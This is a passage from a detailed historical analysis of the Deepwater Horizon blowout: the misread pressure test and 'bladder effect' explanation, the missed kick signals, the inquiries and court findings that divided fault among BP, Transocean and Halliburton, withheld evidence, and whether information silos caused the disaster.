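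The kill line's reading of zero would have been a good result on its own. But Vidrine's reasoning was right, and two open lines into the same well could not correctly read zero and 1,400 psi at the same time. The kill line was not working, and the group accepted its reading.

The spacer may have blocked the kill line. Smith estimated that it would have needed to resist only 100 to 200 psi to stop the flow, so even a partial blockage could have been enough. BP suggested that someone had left a valve closed, but the crew had bled the well through the same line less than an hour earlier. Transocean suggested that mud had remained in the line, although Smith thought the volumes and pressures showed it was full of seawater. Two BP employees suggested that gas had frozen into solid hydrates in the line, but the investigators found no evidence of them. The spacer seems the most likely cause, but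 no one has been able to confirm it.

### The "bladder effect"

BP's witnesses said Anderson attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect" or "annular compressibility". The heavy mud in the riser was supposedly pushing down on the rubber of the closed preventer, which passed the pressure into the well below and up the drill pipe.

This explanation cannot be right. If the rubber had squeezed the fluid beneath it, letting some fluid out would have lowered the pressure and kept it low. But the pressure came back each time the crew bled the well, so something must have been entering it. The squeeze would also have raised the pressure in the kill line. Every industry expert who spoke to the National Commission's investigators said that no such effect exists.

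Nobody in the group seems to have seriously challenged the idea. "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," Anderson reportedly told Kaluza and Vidrine. Revette, the driller, said he had seen it too. Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader from BP, asked about it and accepted the explanation, though he later agreed that the explanation made no sense. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real. Vidrine kept bringing up the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny.

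The men had several reasons to expect the well to pass. It had passed its other tests, and they had heard that the cement job went well. Vidrine recalled taking part in about 50 negative pressure tests without a failure. He said he looked for changes in pressure and took the steady 1,400 psi as a sign that no gas was coming up. But the pressure in a closed, leaking well also steadies once it has risen enough to balance the reservoir pressure.

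The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed the decision to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The group spent about 80 minutes on the mismatch between the two lines, but survivors did not recall anyone discussing whether the well itself had failed. Anderson's standing probably contributed to the decision. A 2009 Transocean appraisal described him as a recognised leader on the rig who consistently made good decisions.

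The shift change made matters worse because Wheeler left about 20 minutes after Anderson arrived, and Kaluza and Vidrine came away from their handover with different understandings of the test. Vidrine testified in 2016 that he would probably have acted differently if he had had the information he lacked, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. The Board also considered fatigue, since Revette was on the 20th of 21 consecutive 12-hour shifts, but did not have enough evidence to call fatigue a cause.

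The story of the bladder effect comes entirely from three BP employees. Lambert testified, but Kaluza's and Vidrine's early accounts survive only in notes by BP's investigators. Anderson, Revette and Stephen Curtis, an assistant driller who was also present, died in the blowout. Randy Ezell, Transocean's senior toolpusher, said he had left before the pressure reached 1,400 psi. Transocean disputes the BP employees' accounts, and all three had good reason to blame a Transocean employee who had died.

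Even so, the accounts agree, and the investigators found no evidence against them. Kaluza also defended the theory in an email to BP's managers after the blowout, writing that "the bladder prevents flow, but we see differential pressure on the other side". The email is good evidence that Kaluza believed the theory, since someone inventing an excuse would be unlikely to endorse the mistake himself. It is much weaker evidence that Anderson was the first to propose it.

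BP and Transocean have also disagreed about who made the decision. When Transocean (2011) announced the results of its own investigation that June, it acknowledged that nobody involved in the test recognised the errors but said that BP approved the result and chose to go on, according to a summary carried by Marine Link. By industry practice, the well site leader has the final word, but the drill crew helps to interpret the readings and can stop the job. The National Commission's investigators concluded that the group had decided together, with Transocean's men arguing that the test was good and BP's eventually agreeing.

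### No criteria, no training and no rule to call shore

Lindner's procedure was the most detailed document the crew had. It specified the volumes of spacer and seawater to pump, then included the instruction to "conduct negative test". Lindner had only a general knowledge of such tests. BP's instructions specified when to run the test in the sequence of steps, but not how to run it or what to do if it failed.

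Nobody had written down:

- the drill pipe pressure to expect when the preventer closed
- how many barrels should come out each time the crew bled the well
- the readings that would count as a pass or a failure

The calculations were simple, and other BP well site leaders made them routinely. Ezell said Anderson had a form with expected drill pipe pressures, but no witness described anyone using it during the test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought a written pressure and an upper limit would have helped the crew notice at the start that they had not pumped enough seawater.

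That afternoon, Hafle called Kaluza about the test and got the impression that Kaluza "wasn't really clear" on the procedure. The call seems to have ended without settling the matter. Kaluza later told BP's investigators that he and Hafle had not talked about what to do if the test failed.

Neither BP, Transocean nor the industry had a standard procedure for the test, and federal rules did not require one until after the blowout. BP's managers said afterwards that Transocean's crew knew how to do the test. Transocean acknowledged that it did not train its crews in the test and that its Well Control Handbook did not describe it. It argued that its men were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret such complicated results. The National Commission's investigators found this hard to reconcile with the crew's other duties, because Transocean expected its crews to recognise a kick, and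 a negative pressure test is a deliberate check for one.

Anderson had influence largely because there was no written limit. The group had to judge 1,400 psi by experience, and he was the one who said he had seen it before. If the procedure had stated that any pressure returning after a bleed meant the test had failed, someone with doubts could have cited that rule instead of arguing with a respected colleague.

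Neither company required the rig to report the result to shore. Both expected people to call if they needed help or felt uncomfortable, as the rig had done the day before over the float valves. According to Morel, BP's decision tree said to contact Guide if the test was unsuccessful, but this didn't help because the group had persuaded itself that the test was a success. A rule to send in every result would have shown the two readings to an engineer who had not spent the evening discussing them. Morel's instructions did require the rig to send in the result of a later test, on the cement plug near the top of the well.

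Guide later said that, given those pressures, he would have expected a call. Pleasant testified that Kaluza did call Guide after the first test, but Guide denied it, and the telephone records are inconclusive. They do show that Guide called the rig several times during the test. He said he was asking how a visit by company executives was going and never spoke to the well site leaders.

### The visitors and the call to Hafle

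The executives included two of BP's most senior drilling managers in the Gulf, Pat O'Bryan and David Sims. The tour group entered the drill shack, the cabin from which the driller runs the rig, around the time the riser level was falling. Daun Winslow, a Transocean executive, could tell the crew was confused about something. When the tour moved on after about five minutes, he asked Harrell and Ezell to stay and help. They stayed about another 15 minutes and helped deal with the leak in the preventer.

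The pressure reached 1,400 psi only after the visitors had gone. These experienced people were still within walking distance, but they had seen only the part of the problem that the crew appeared to have solved. The National Commission's investigators found no sign that the well site leaders or the drill crew asked anyone else for advice, on the rig or ashore.

Vidrine spoke to Hafle in Houston at about 8:52 p.m., almost an hour after the group had accepted the test. Accounts differ on who made the call. According to Hafle's interview notes, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Vidrine called first, the line dropped and Hafle called back. Vidrine wanted to discuss the cement plug. Hafle asked how things were going, and said good night after Vidrine told him that the day crew had "screwed up" the test, that he had run another, and that nothing had come out of the kill line.

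In one set of notes from Vidrine's interviews, he called the test "squirrelly" but told Hafle there was no problem. In another, he mentioned the 1,400 psi but said the crew would have noticed a kick. Other notes suggest that he did not give Hafle the figure. The trial judge later made a finding on whether he did.

Whatever Vidrine said, Hafle had the rig's data on his computer screen and could have checked the test pressures. He had also taken part in the onshore discussions about the cement. But Vidrine was describing a problem he considered solved, and neither man treated the call as a review of the test. By later estimates, the well had become underbalanced between 8:50 and 8:52, so oil and gas were starting to flow into it during the call.

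### The last two hours

The crew began replacing the mud in the riser with seawater at 8:02 p.m. Transocean had described the danger of doing this in its North Sea advisories, which nobody on the rig appears to have seen. The readings below are from Sperry Drilling's log, the only surviving record of the rig's data. Most of the times and pressures come from the National Commission's investigators.

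| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 8:02 | The crew pumped seawater straight from the sea, bypassing the pits | To spot a gain, someone had to compare volumes by hand |
| 8:34 | The crew switched the returning mud to another pit and emptied sand traps into the active pits | The active pits no longer showed what was coming out of the well |
| 9:01 to 9:08 | Drill pipe pressure rose by about 100 psi with the pumps at a constant rate | It should have kept falling as seawater replaced heavier fluid |
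| 9:08 to 9:14 | Pressure rose by about 250 psi with the pumps off | It should have stayed level |
| 9:10 | The crew began sending the returning fluid overboard | The fluid bypassed the pits, Sperry's flow meter and the gas sensors |
| 9:30 to 9:35 | Pressure rose by about 550 psi with the pumps off | Fluid was moving in the well |
| 9:38 | After the crew tried to bleed it off, pressure rose by about 600 psi | The well was refilling the pressure they released |

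Keith, the mudlogger, was supposed to be a second pair of eyes for the driller, but he sat in a separate windowless cabin and had not taken part in the discussion of the test. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, his only basis for concluding that the well had passed was that the crew had gone on to the next step. He therefore did not know about the unexplained 1,400 psi, which would have given him a reason to be suspicious of later changes.

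The drill crew did not tell Keith when they switched pits at 8:34. He noticed a slow rise in the active pits and called Lindner, who said mud was coming from the sand traps. Keith later asked Curtis why the pumps were starting up in stages. "That's the way we're going to do it this time," Curtis replied. Each answer explained a reading but gave Keith little idea of what the crew was doing overall.

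Keith was uneasy about so many fluid transfers but did not say so. Cathleenia Willis, the day-shift mudlogger, had told an assistant driller, Donald Clark, that pumping mud to a supply boat would make it harder for her to monitor the pits. Clark said he would deal with it but never got back to her. That transfer had ended by 5:17 p.m., so it did not hide the later kick, but the exchange suggests that Keith might have achieved little by speaking up.

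Keith also missed signs that he could see. He took a break of about ten minutes shortly before 9 p.m. and noticed nothing wrong when he reviewed the log afterwards. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check that the oil-based mud was out of the riser and that they could legally discharge what followed. Flow from the well continued for about a minute longer than usual. Keith looked at the camera on the flow line and thought it had stopped. The Board estimated that about nine barrels a minute were entering the well by then.

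Transocean's crew had its own flow meter, which could still measure fluid going overboard, but for some reason it did not alert them. The meter's data was lost when the rig sank. Vidrine had gone back to his office to do paperwork. At about 9:17 a pressure relief valve on one of the pumps blew, and the driller sent several men to repair it. When Ezell called the drill shack a few minutes later to ask how the displacement was going, Anderson told him, "It's going fine. I've got this."

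By 9:30 Revette and Anderson had noticed a mismatch between the drill pipe and kill line pressures, similar to the one during the test. They shut down the pumps and watched the gauges. They did not check whether the well was flowing, which was the usual first step, or mention the problem to Keith, Ezell, Harrell or Vidrine. A Transocean officer who visited the drill shack at the time described the two men as concerned but calm. The oil and gas had not yet reached the riser, and the National Commission's investigators thought the crew still had plenty of time to close the blowout preventer.

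All evening, Sperry Drilling's readings also reached BP's Houston offices, where nobody was watching them for a kick. Anadarko, MOEX and Sperry Drilling's own staff in Houston and Lafayette, Louisiana, could also see the readings, but they were not looking for kicks either. BP and its partners used the data to study the geology, and Sperry Drilling used them for quality control and customer support.

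An engineer ashore would have had some of the same difficulties as Keith. The feed did not include video or Transocean's flow meter, and it could not show why the crew was moving fluid between tanks. The 100 psi rise after 9:01 was hard to see on the log's trend lines. But the transfers did not distort the drill pipe pressure, and the 1,400 psi reading was large and lasted more than an hour. Someone watching from Houston would probably have been most useful during the test, when that reading appeared, before the crew started removing the mud from the riser.

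Between 9:40 and 9:43 p.m. mud spilled onto the rig floor and shot up through the derrick. Anderson closed an annular preventer at 9:41, but gas was already in the riser and expanding. Keith first realised the well was flowing when he heard what sounded like rain outside his cabin and smelled gas. The first explosion came at 9:49.

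## What investigators and the court found, and what the companies withheld

After the blowout, BP, Transocean and Halliburton each complained that another company had failed to provide information. The public inquiries blamed all three. In September 2014 a federal court assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. Halliburton and BP also withheld information after the accident. Halliburton refused to explain its cement tests to investigators, and its employees deleted computer models of the cement job. BP left an important phone call out of its published report.

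### Who should have told whom

Six main inquiries published their findings between 2010 and 2016. BP's was published first, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board was the last to finish its series, which began with *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014).

| Inquiry | Published | Main failures to share information |
|---|---|---|
| BP | September 2010 | Halliburton did not give BP complete results for the cement; Transocean did not tell BP about most changes to the blowout preventer |
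| National Commission and its Chief Counsel | January and February 2011 | Halliburton did not report bad tests; BP did not explain the cement risks to the rig; Transocean did not tell the crew about its North Sea near miss |
| Transocean | June 2011 | BP did not tell the drill crew about the risks of the cement job |
| BOEMRE, with the Coast Guard | September 2011 | BP did not tell Transocean how its decisions had increased the risk |
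| National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council | December 2011 | Operators' and contractors' staff had uneven knowledge of an operation that the operator was supposed to oversee as a whole |
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board | June 2014 to 2016 | BP and Transocean never settled who was responsible for each barrier; the mudlogger did not hear about the odd test readings |

All six agreed that the cement failed, that the people running the negative pressure test misread it, and that the crew reacted to the kick too late. They disagreed mainly about why each failure happened and whose job it was to prevent it.

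BP's investigators reported eight findings, and only the one on the pressure test mentions BP employees. Five of the others concern the drill crew's response or the rig's equipment, which were Transocean's responsibility. Another concerns the foamed cement Halliburton designed. PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010) reported that the companies BP blamed were angry. Transocean called the report "self-serving" and said the real cause was BP's "fatally flawed well design", according to the Miami Herald (2010).

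BP was more candid in its recommendations. Its investigators wanted the company to write down what counts as a pass or a failure in a negative pressure test, and whose permission a crew needs if the readings fall outside those limits. They wanted BP's own cementing specialists to approve the plans for every critical cement job. They also proposed that the American Petroleum Institute develop a recommended practice for designing and testing foamed cement in high-pressure wells. These recommendations suggest that the fault did not lie mostly with BP's contractors.

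BP complained that Transocean had modified the blowout preventer several times without informing BP, apart from two changes that BP had requested. But BP's auditors had already found in September 2009 that the maintenance records for the blowout preventer were inaccurate, so BP knew that it could not rely on the information about the device in Transocean's system.

Transocean's investigators blamed BP for poor risk management and for withholding information about the cement from the drill crew. BOEMRE supported the second charge, concluding that BP had not told Transocean about the growing risk or about four BP decisions that had made the cement job or the abandonment riskier, including the choice to rely on a single cement barrier. This does not clear Transocean, whose crew could see the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and whose managers had not shared the best warning about such readings outside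 the North Sea.

BP and Transocean each said that others had failed to inform it. The public inquiries also asked whether each company had requested the information it lacked and whether it had told its own employees what it knew. BP fell short in requesting information, because it pumped the cement without a good stability result, and Transocean fell short in informing its own employees.

When the National Commission published its findings, BP said they matched its own conclusion that the accident had multiple causes, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. Both investigations did find multiple causes, but the Commission's investigators had traced every technical failure to management. BP's team had confined itself to more immediate causes and suggested that the company might look into "potential systemic issues" later.

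### Additives, test methods and witnesses

Halliburton refused to give its proprietary additives to CSI, BP's test laboratory, so BP's investigators could not have several tests done, which they listed in their report. They had wanted to test the foamed cement at the well's temperature and pressure, see how mud and other fluids contaminated it, and measure how Halliburton's defoamer, retarder and other additives affected its stability.

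The trial judge later found that two of those additives, the defoamer and the retarder, had made the foam unstable. CSI's substitutes did similar jobs but were different chemicals, so its tests could show only that this general type of cement tended to fail. Halliburton's objection to the substitutes was therefore fair, though Halliburton had made them necessary.

The National Commission's investigators got further, although Congress had not given them the power to compel testimony or documents. Halliburton supplied stock materials for Chevron's tests but would not say how its own laboratory had prepared the samples in February and April, in particular whether it had stirred the slurry before foaming it. When the investigators tried to ask BP and others how best to run the new tests, Halliburton demanded that they stop. The investigators agreed and designed the tests with Chevron's staff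 and one independent expert.

Halliburton handed over some laboratory documents, which gave the stirring times, but only after Chevron had finished. The investigators asked for written pass criteria and for interviews with Gagliano, his supervisors and anyone who could explain the laboratory's standard practice. Halliburton replied that it had already let them interview Gagliano and a cement expert, but those interviews took place before the investigators learned about the failed tests. The company declined the new requests, calling them "adversarial depositions" meant to defend conclusions the investigators had already reached.

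The National Commission's investigators suggested that Halliburton would have shared the information if it had been favourable. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a company facing thousands of lawsuits has reasons to keep its employees out of recorded interviews even when their evidence would help. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence of legal caution than of what the witnesses would have said.

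Halliburton had a commercial reason to keep its additives secret, because a rival that analysed them might copy them. The Chevron tests showed that this need not prevent an investigation, since a laboratory can measure whether a foam is stable without publishing what is in it. Halliburton also seems to have cared more about who tested its products than about keeping the recipe secret. It had refused to supply them to a laboratory working for BP, its customer and soon to be its opponent in court, but was willing to send them to Chevron's laboratory for the Commission's tests.

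Trade secrecy is an even weaker reason for withholding the test methods. A competitor would learn little of use from how long a technician stirs a sample or what density counts as a pass, but an outsider needs both to interpret the result. With the materials alone, Chevron could find out whether the cement could make a stable foam, but not why Halliburton's laboratory had once obtained a better result.

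The investigators wrote that their lack of subpoena power had not "meaningfully" hindered their work as a whole, because most companies and witnesses cooperated. It plainly did hinder their work on the cement tests. They recommended a standing body to investigate offshore accidents, perhaps modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The new body would have technical expertise and the power to compel evidence, and would look for facts without deciding legal liability.

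### The deleted computer models

Halliburton blamed the cement's failure on BP's decision to use six centralizers instead of 21. In early May 2010, it set up an internal group to examine the blowout, including the number of centralizers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence in Connection with Deepwater Horizon*, the company's cementing technology director, Anthony Badalamenti, told a senior program manager to simulate the cement job with six centralizers and with 21. The manager used Displace 3D, software Halliburton was developing to model how fluids move through a well.

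The models showed little difference between six centralizers and 21. Badalamenti told the manager to destroy the results, and the manager did. Around June, Badalamenti asked a more experienced employee to run the comparison again. This employee reached the same conclusion, and Badalamenti told him to "get rid of" the models, which he did after some delay. Forensic specialists later tried to recover the files and failed.

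In December 2011, BP asked a judge to penalise Halliburton for its handling of the models and its cement tests (Jackson Free Press). In July 2013, Halliburton agreed to plead guilty to destroying evidence. The maximum fine was $200,000 (Stempel and Reddall, *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destroying Gulf Spill Evidence*), the amount the Deepwater Horizon had cost BP every five hours. Halliburton also accepted three years of probation and separately made a voluntary payment of $55 million to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation (Carrier Management, 2013).

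A federal judge accepted the plea later that year and imposed the maximum fine. She credited the company for reporting the deletions itself, cooperating with prosecutors and trying hard to recover the data. Prosecutors charged Badalamenti the same day, and he later pleaded guilty and received a year's probation.

The deleted models did not prove that the centralizers were irrelevant, because Displace 3D was still in development and nobody can now check what the two employees entered. But the employees had run the comparison separately and got the same result, which contradicted what Halliburton was telling the public. The result was also hard to reconcile with Halliburton's older OptiCem software, which had predicted channelling and severe gas flow before the job. Engineers planning other wells would have wanted to know why two programs from the same company gave such different results.

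### The phone call missing from BP's report

The civil trial opened in February 2013 at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in New Orleans, before Judge Carl Barbier and without a jury. He published his ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, on 4 September 2014. Much of it depends on Vidrine's telephone call with Hafle, the BP engineer in Houston, at 8:52 p.m. on the night of the blowout.

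Neither man testified at the trial. Barbier relied on notes that BP's investigators made when they interviewed Hafle on 8 July 2010, with Hafle's own lawyers and one of BP's present. According to these notes, Vidrine told Hafle that the kill line had shown no pressure but the drill pipe still had pressure on it. Hafle answered that this could not happen in a properly arranged test, and suggested that there might be trapped pressure or a valve in the wrong position. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied with the test, and Hafle let the matter drop.

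Barbier therefore found that Vidrine had told Hafle about the conflicting readings, although the passage the judge quoted does not mention 1,400 psi. The call ended at 9:02. Barbier estimated that oil and gas did not pass the blowout preventer until at least 9:38, so either man had 36 minutes to order a new test. For a new test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the preventer, which alone would have secured the well. Instead, Vidrine approved restarting the pumps at 9:14. There is no evidence that he told Transocean's crew what Hafle had said.

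BP's investigators knew about the call when they wrote their report, but they wrote that they had found "no evidence" that anyone on the rig had consulted people outside the team about the abnormal pressure. Mark Bly, who led the investigation, testified that they left the call out because it came after the group had accepted the test. Barbier called the "no evidence" statement "patently false" and inferred that BP had omitted the call to avoid further blame.

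Bly was right that the call could not have influenced the original decision, but it was relevant to his team's investigation of the blowout because it was a chance to reverse that decision while there was still time. Readers of BP's report could not have learned that an engineer ashore had recognised the contradiction.

The notes are imperfect evidence. BP made no transcripts of its interviews and did not ask witnesses to check the notes. Hafle had a reason to say he had spotted the problem, though saying so also invited the question of why he did nothing. But BP's own staff wrote the notes, and they seem unlikely to have invented an exchange so damaging to the company.

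The National Commission's investigators had found no sign that the well site leaders sought anyone else's advice about the test. Barbier, however, found that Hafle, the engineer ashore, heard about the contradictory readings and that the well site leader heard that they made no sense, but neither acted on what he had heard. Hafle had told BP's investigators that he had expected a poor cement job, which Barbier thought made his inaction "inexplicable".

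Judge Barbier also disagreed with the Commission's investigators about who had invented the "bladder effect". They had attributed it to experienced members of Transocean's crew. He thought it more likely that Kaluza had come up with it, partly because Kaluza's email defending the theory after the blowout did not credit Anderson. BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf had replied to that email with more than 500 question marks. Barbier said that who invented the theory did not affect BP's responsibility, because its well site leaders should have rejected the idea whoever suggested it.

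### Unstable cement that carried no legal blame

Barbier agreed with the Commission's investigators that the foamed cement was unstable, and he blamed the defoamer and the extra retarder. He cited an email of 7 December 2009 in which Gagliano told Hafle and Morel that they could not foam some leftover cement on an earlier rig because it contained the same defoamer. Halliburton's internal procedures also advised against foaming cement that contained defoamer. Four months later, on Halliburton's recommendation, BP used a leftover blend containing that defoamer.

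Halliburton answered that Gagliano had added a surfactant, a chemical that helps keep the bubbles stable. An expert for the government agreed that enough surfactant could overcome the defoamer, but said this made testing more important. Barbier concluded that both companies had understood the risk. BP also had a financial reason to accept the risk, because it had already paid for the leftover cement and would have had to pay to dispose of it.

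He then decided that the instability had not caused the blowout. In his view, the crew had broken the casing on 19 April while trying to free the float valves. The break was in the shoe track, the last 190 feet or so of casing below the valves. The cement flowed through the break into the wrong place, where even a perfect foam could not have sealed off all the oil and gas.

No other official inquiry had settled on this explanation. The National Commission's investigators thought nobody might ever know exactly why the cement failed, and counted its poor design among the risks. BOEMRE offered three likely explanations: the cement had changed places with mud, mud had contaminated it, or the crew had pumped it too far. Investigators can leave the question open, but a judge in a civil case has to decide which account is more likely than not. Barbier's finding therefore settles the legal question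 more firmly than it establishes why the cement failed.

Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", including the deleted models and some unofficial tests after the accident. But he assigned the company no fault for this because the unstable foam cement had not caused the blowout. Halliburton's 3 percent share of the fault came entirely from the work of its mudlogger, Keith.

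Barbier was fairly lenient with Keith. He thought a competent person could have missed the 100 psi rise in drill pipe pressure after 9:01 p.m., which was gradual and looked slight on a moving screen. Industry guidance listed a fall in that pressure, not a rise, as a sign of a kick. But he found that both Keith and the drill crew should have noticed the rise of about 250 psi after 9:08, when the pumps were off, and that someone should have investigated before the pumps started again. The Commission's investigators had criticised the same people for missing a series of signals, but had not distinguished so sharply between the signals.

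He also held BP partly responsible for the missed signs because it had allowed the fluid transfers that made the well hard to monitor. BP had not given the crew a schedule of expected pressures at each stage, which would have helped when the tank levels and flow readings became unreliable.

### How the court divided the fault

Transocean's 30 percent share of the fault reflected several failures. Its crew had misread the test, missed the second pressure rise and failed to close in the well at 9:31, when they stopped the pumps because of another odd reading. They then sent the gas through a separator on the rig instead of overboard. The blowout preventer's automatic system, which should have cut the pipe and sealed the well after the explosions, had a flat battery in one control unit and a wrongly wired valve in the other. Barbier found that the system would probably have worked if Transocean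 had maintained it.

On 12 February 2010 Cameron, which made the blowout preventer, warned Transocean that batteries in a spare control unit had run down within a year. Transocean's policy was to change such batteries every year, but the battery that failed at Macondo dated from November 2007.

BP's share of the fault was larger partly because it had the final say on the pressure test and more time to consider its decisions. Barbier also weighed what each company knew. He noted in Transocean's favour that the drill crew, unlike Vidrine, "did not have the benefit" of Hafle's remark about the readings.

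Barbier found BP guilty of gross negligence and wilful misconduct under the Clean Water Act, the federal law that sets penalties for oil spills. The government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the situation demands. BP argued that it also required awareness of the risk. Barbier preferred the government's definition but found that BP's conduct met both, because Vidrine and Hafle had been reckless. As a separate ground, he found that a series of lesser failings together amounted to gross negligence. These included drilling the last 100 feet with little safety margin, skipping the cement log and using leftover material as a spacer. He attributed all three to the pursuit of profit.

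The finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 a barrel to $4,000 or $4,300, depending on which regulation applied. For a spill of 4 million barrels, the maximum rose from $4.4 billion to at least $16 billion. Barbier also thought BP deserved punitive damages, but precedent in his circuit allowed them only if the misconduct came from company policy or from an official who made policy, and Vidrine and Hafle were too junior to count as policymakers. For the pollution penalty, however, BP was responsible for what its employees knew and did, whatever their rank. BP asked Barbier to reconsider, and he refused on 13 November 2014, according to JD Supra.

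The ruling gives companies mixed incentives to share safety information. BP was worse off because one employee told another that the test made no sense and neither acted. Halliburton paid nothing extra for withholding bad test results, since the judge found that the cement would have failed anyway. Civil courts divide fault according to who caused the harm, so a company that conceals a real danger can escape liability if a different danger causes the harm, even though the concealment put those relying on the company at risk.

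### The criminal cases

BP pleaded guilty in January 2013 to manslaughter over the 11 deaths and agreed to pay $4 billion, and Transocean pleaded guilty the next month to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act and agreed to pay $400 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Halliburton's former manager charged with destroying evidence after 2010 oil spill*. Both companies admitted negligence over the pressure test. BP stated in its plea that its well site leaders had failed during the test to alert engineers ashore to the signs of trouble. That is compatible with Barbier's findings, because Vidrine spoke to Hafle only after the test had ended.

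Prosecutors also charged Kaluza and Vidrine with manslaughter, but dropped the last of those charges in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act and received probation. Kaluza went to trial on the same charge, and a jury acquitted him in February 2016.

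## Whether missing information caused the blowout

The investigations and the trial showed that BP, Transocean and Halliburton failed to share much of what they knew about the Macondo well. It is harder to say whether these silos caused the blowout. They did only if someone who received the missing information would have acted on it, and that action would have kept oil and gas off the rig. The evidence that both conditions were met is strongest for the pressure test on 20 April, although BP's and Transocean's workers could all see the decisive figure in that test. The evidence is weaker for the cement tests, where one company kept a bad result from another.

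### Five ways the information failed

- Never sent: Halliburton did not give BP the foam stability test of 13 April, which had failed.
- Sent but not flagged or readable: Halliburton emailed BP the failed test of 17 February twice without pointing out that it was a failure.
- Sent to the wrong people: Transocean sent its fullest account of the Sedco 711 incident only to its North Sea staff.
- Seen by everyone but misread: the group running the pressure test saw 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and decided that the well was sealed.
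- Available but watched by nobody: the rig's live data reached BP's offices in Houston, where no one was checking them for a kick.

Better communication between and within the companies could have solved the problems with the cement results and the advisory, but someone still had to interpret the pressure reading correctly and look at the live data.

### What proper sharing would have changed

If Halliburton had reported the failed 13 April foam test as soon as it had the result, around 15 April, BP would have had about four days before the cement job. Morel was already pressing for results and knew that more retarder might upset the foam, so he would probably have asked for at least another test. But a stable foam might not have prevented the blowout, since it remains unclear why the cement failed and the trial judge did not think the foam was the cause. The case that this one result would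 have prevented the blowout is therefore weak, though it might have helped indirectly by giving BP a reason to keep the cement logging team on the rig.

A clear warning about the February test would have given BP six weeks to respond instead of four days. Cunningham, BP's cementing expert, objected to the recipe as soon as he saw it after the accident, which is the best evidence that a competent reader would have acted on such a warning. He had seen none of the laboratory data before then. But Guide believed that Cunningham had "vetted" the cement programme, so Guide had little reason to ask for another review. A clearer report would probably have led to a better recipe, but because it is uncertain why the cement failed, a better recipe might not have prevented the blowout.

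In *Decisões desastrosas* (2022), the Portuguese edition of his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubted that sending the North Sea lesson to the Gulf would have been enough. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had not learned from its own slow response to the kick of 8 March, so a document about another rig might have had no more effect. Hopkins thought a written appeal for vigilance was predictably useless because drillers learn mostly from experience, and theirs had taught them that they could relax at the end of a well without anything going wrong.

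Elsewhere in the book, Hopkins wrote that the blowout would not have happened if Transocean had implemented the lessons of the North Sea incident. The two statements are compatible, because implementing a lesson takes more than circulating it. He suggested checking whether crews monitored their wells at every stage, and having mudloggers report regularly on anything that hindered their work. Such measures might well have prevented the blowout, but there is little evidence that the advisory alone would have.

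A correct interpretation of the 1,400 psi reading would almost certainly have prevented the blowout, because the riser was still full of heavy mud and the crew had time to put mud back into the well and arrange a repair. Someone could have sent both pressure readings ashore before the group accepted the test. Guide, Walz, Sims and Cocales each told the National Commission's investigators that the "bladder effect" does not exist and that they would have insisted on more testing. The investigators called these statements self-serving but believed them.

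Hafle let the matter drop, which is evidence against this. But he heard about the readings only after the group had accepted the test, from a colleague who said he was satisfied. An engineer whose approval the rig needed to continue would have had a much stronger reason to object. Passing on the information would have been more likely to change the outcome in this case than in the other four.

Shell, Statoil and several other companies ran centres where onshore staff oversaw live data from their rigs, though the centres varied in sophistication, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council. Someone doing this job in Houston could have seen both the 1,400 psi reading and the later rise in pressure in time to act. But Keith had the same data and missed the rise, and Hafle had the data on his screen. A dedicated watcher would have improved the chances of catching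 the problem, but would also have had to trust the readings over the judgement of the people on the rig.

### Whether more information would have helped

One objection to blaming silos is that the companies made poor use of the information they had. BP had the results of a failed foam test but went ahead with the cement job. Employees of both BP and Transocean saw the decisive pressure reading and explained it away.

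Other warnings reached the right people but had no effect. In his email to Sims on 17 April, Guide reported that the well site leaders felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants", and wrote that the operation would not succeed if it continued like this. Sims replied that he had to go to dance practice and they could talk in the afternoon. Sims later said he had taken the message as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support this account. Even so, a manager who could have paused the work knew that the well site leaders were struggling to keep up.

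People on the rig had also heard that the cement was risky. Hopkins reports that Transocean's senior man on board had doubts about using nitrogen in the cement, and said this was what the cutters in the blowout preventer were for. BP's senior man reportedly advised people to be careful with the nitrogen and to be ready to close the preventer. Neither remark seems to have made anyone more suspicious during the pressure test.

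The reply to this objection is that people who know a barrier is doubtful read an odd result differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this can make:

odds of a leak after the reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if the well leaks ÷ chance of the reading if it is sound)

Suppose the men thought the reading was ten times as likely in a leaking well as in a sound one. If they first put the chance of a leak at 1 in 100, the reading should have raised it to about 9 percent. If they had known enough about the cement to start at 1 in 4, the reading should have raised it to about 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who knew about the cement could have been alarmed by a reading that reassured someone who didn't.

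The men testing the well probably began by thinking the cement was unlikely to have failed. Hopkins cites two company men from different rigs who had never seen a test of the cement fail. The National Commission's investigators thought that a crew should always allow for cement failure. They also thought BP's engineers could easily have told the rig that failure was more likely than usual at Macondo and that any unusual pressure needed extra attention.

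The formula also shows that a warning would have had a limited effect. Anyone who fully believed in the bladder effect would have expected 1,400 psi even in a sound well, so the reading would not have changed their estimate. But if that estimate had started at 1 in 4, they would still have had good reason to want more evidence before removing the mud. A full account of the cement's risks would probably have made Anderson's explanation harder to accept, though a passing remark about nitrogen evidently had not.

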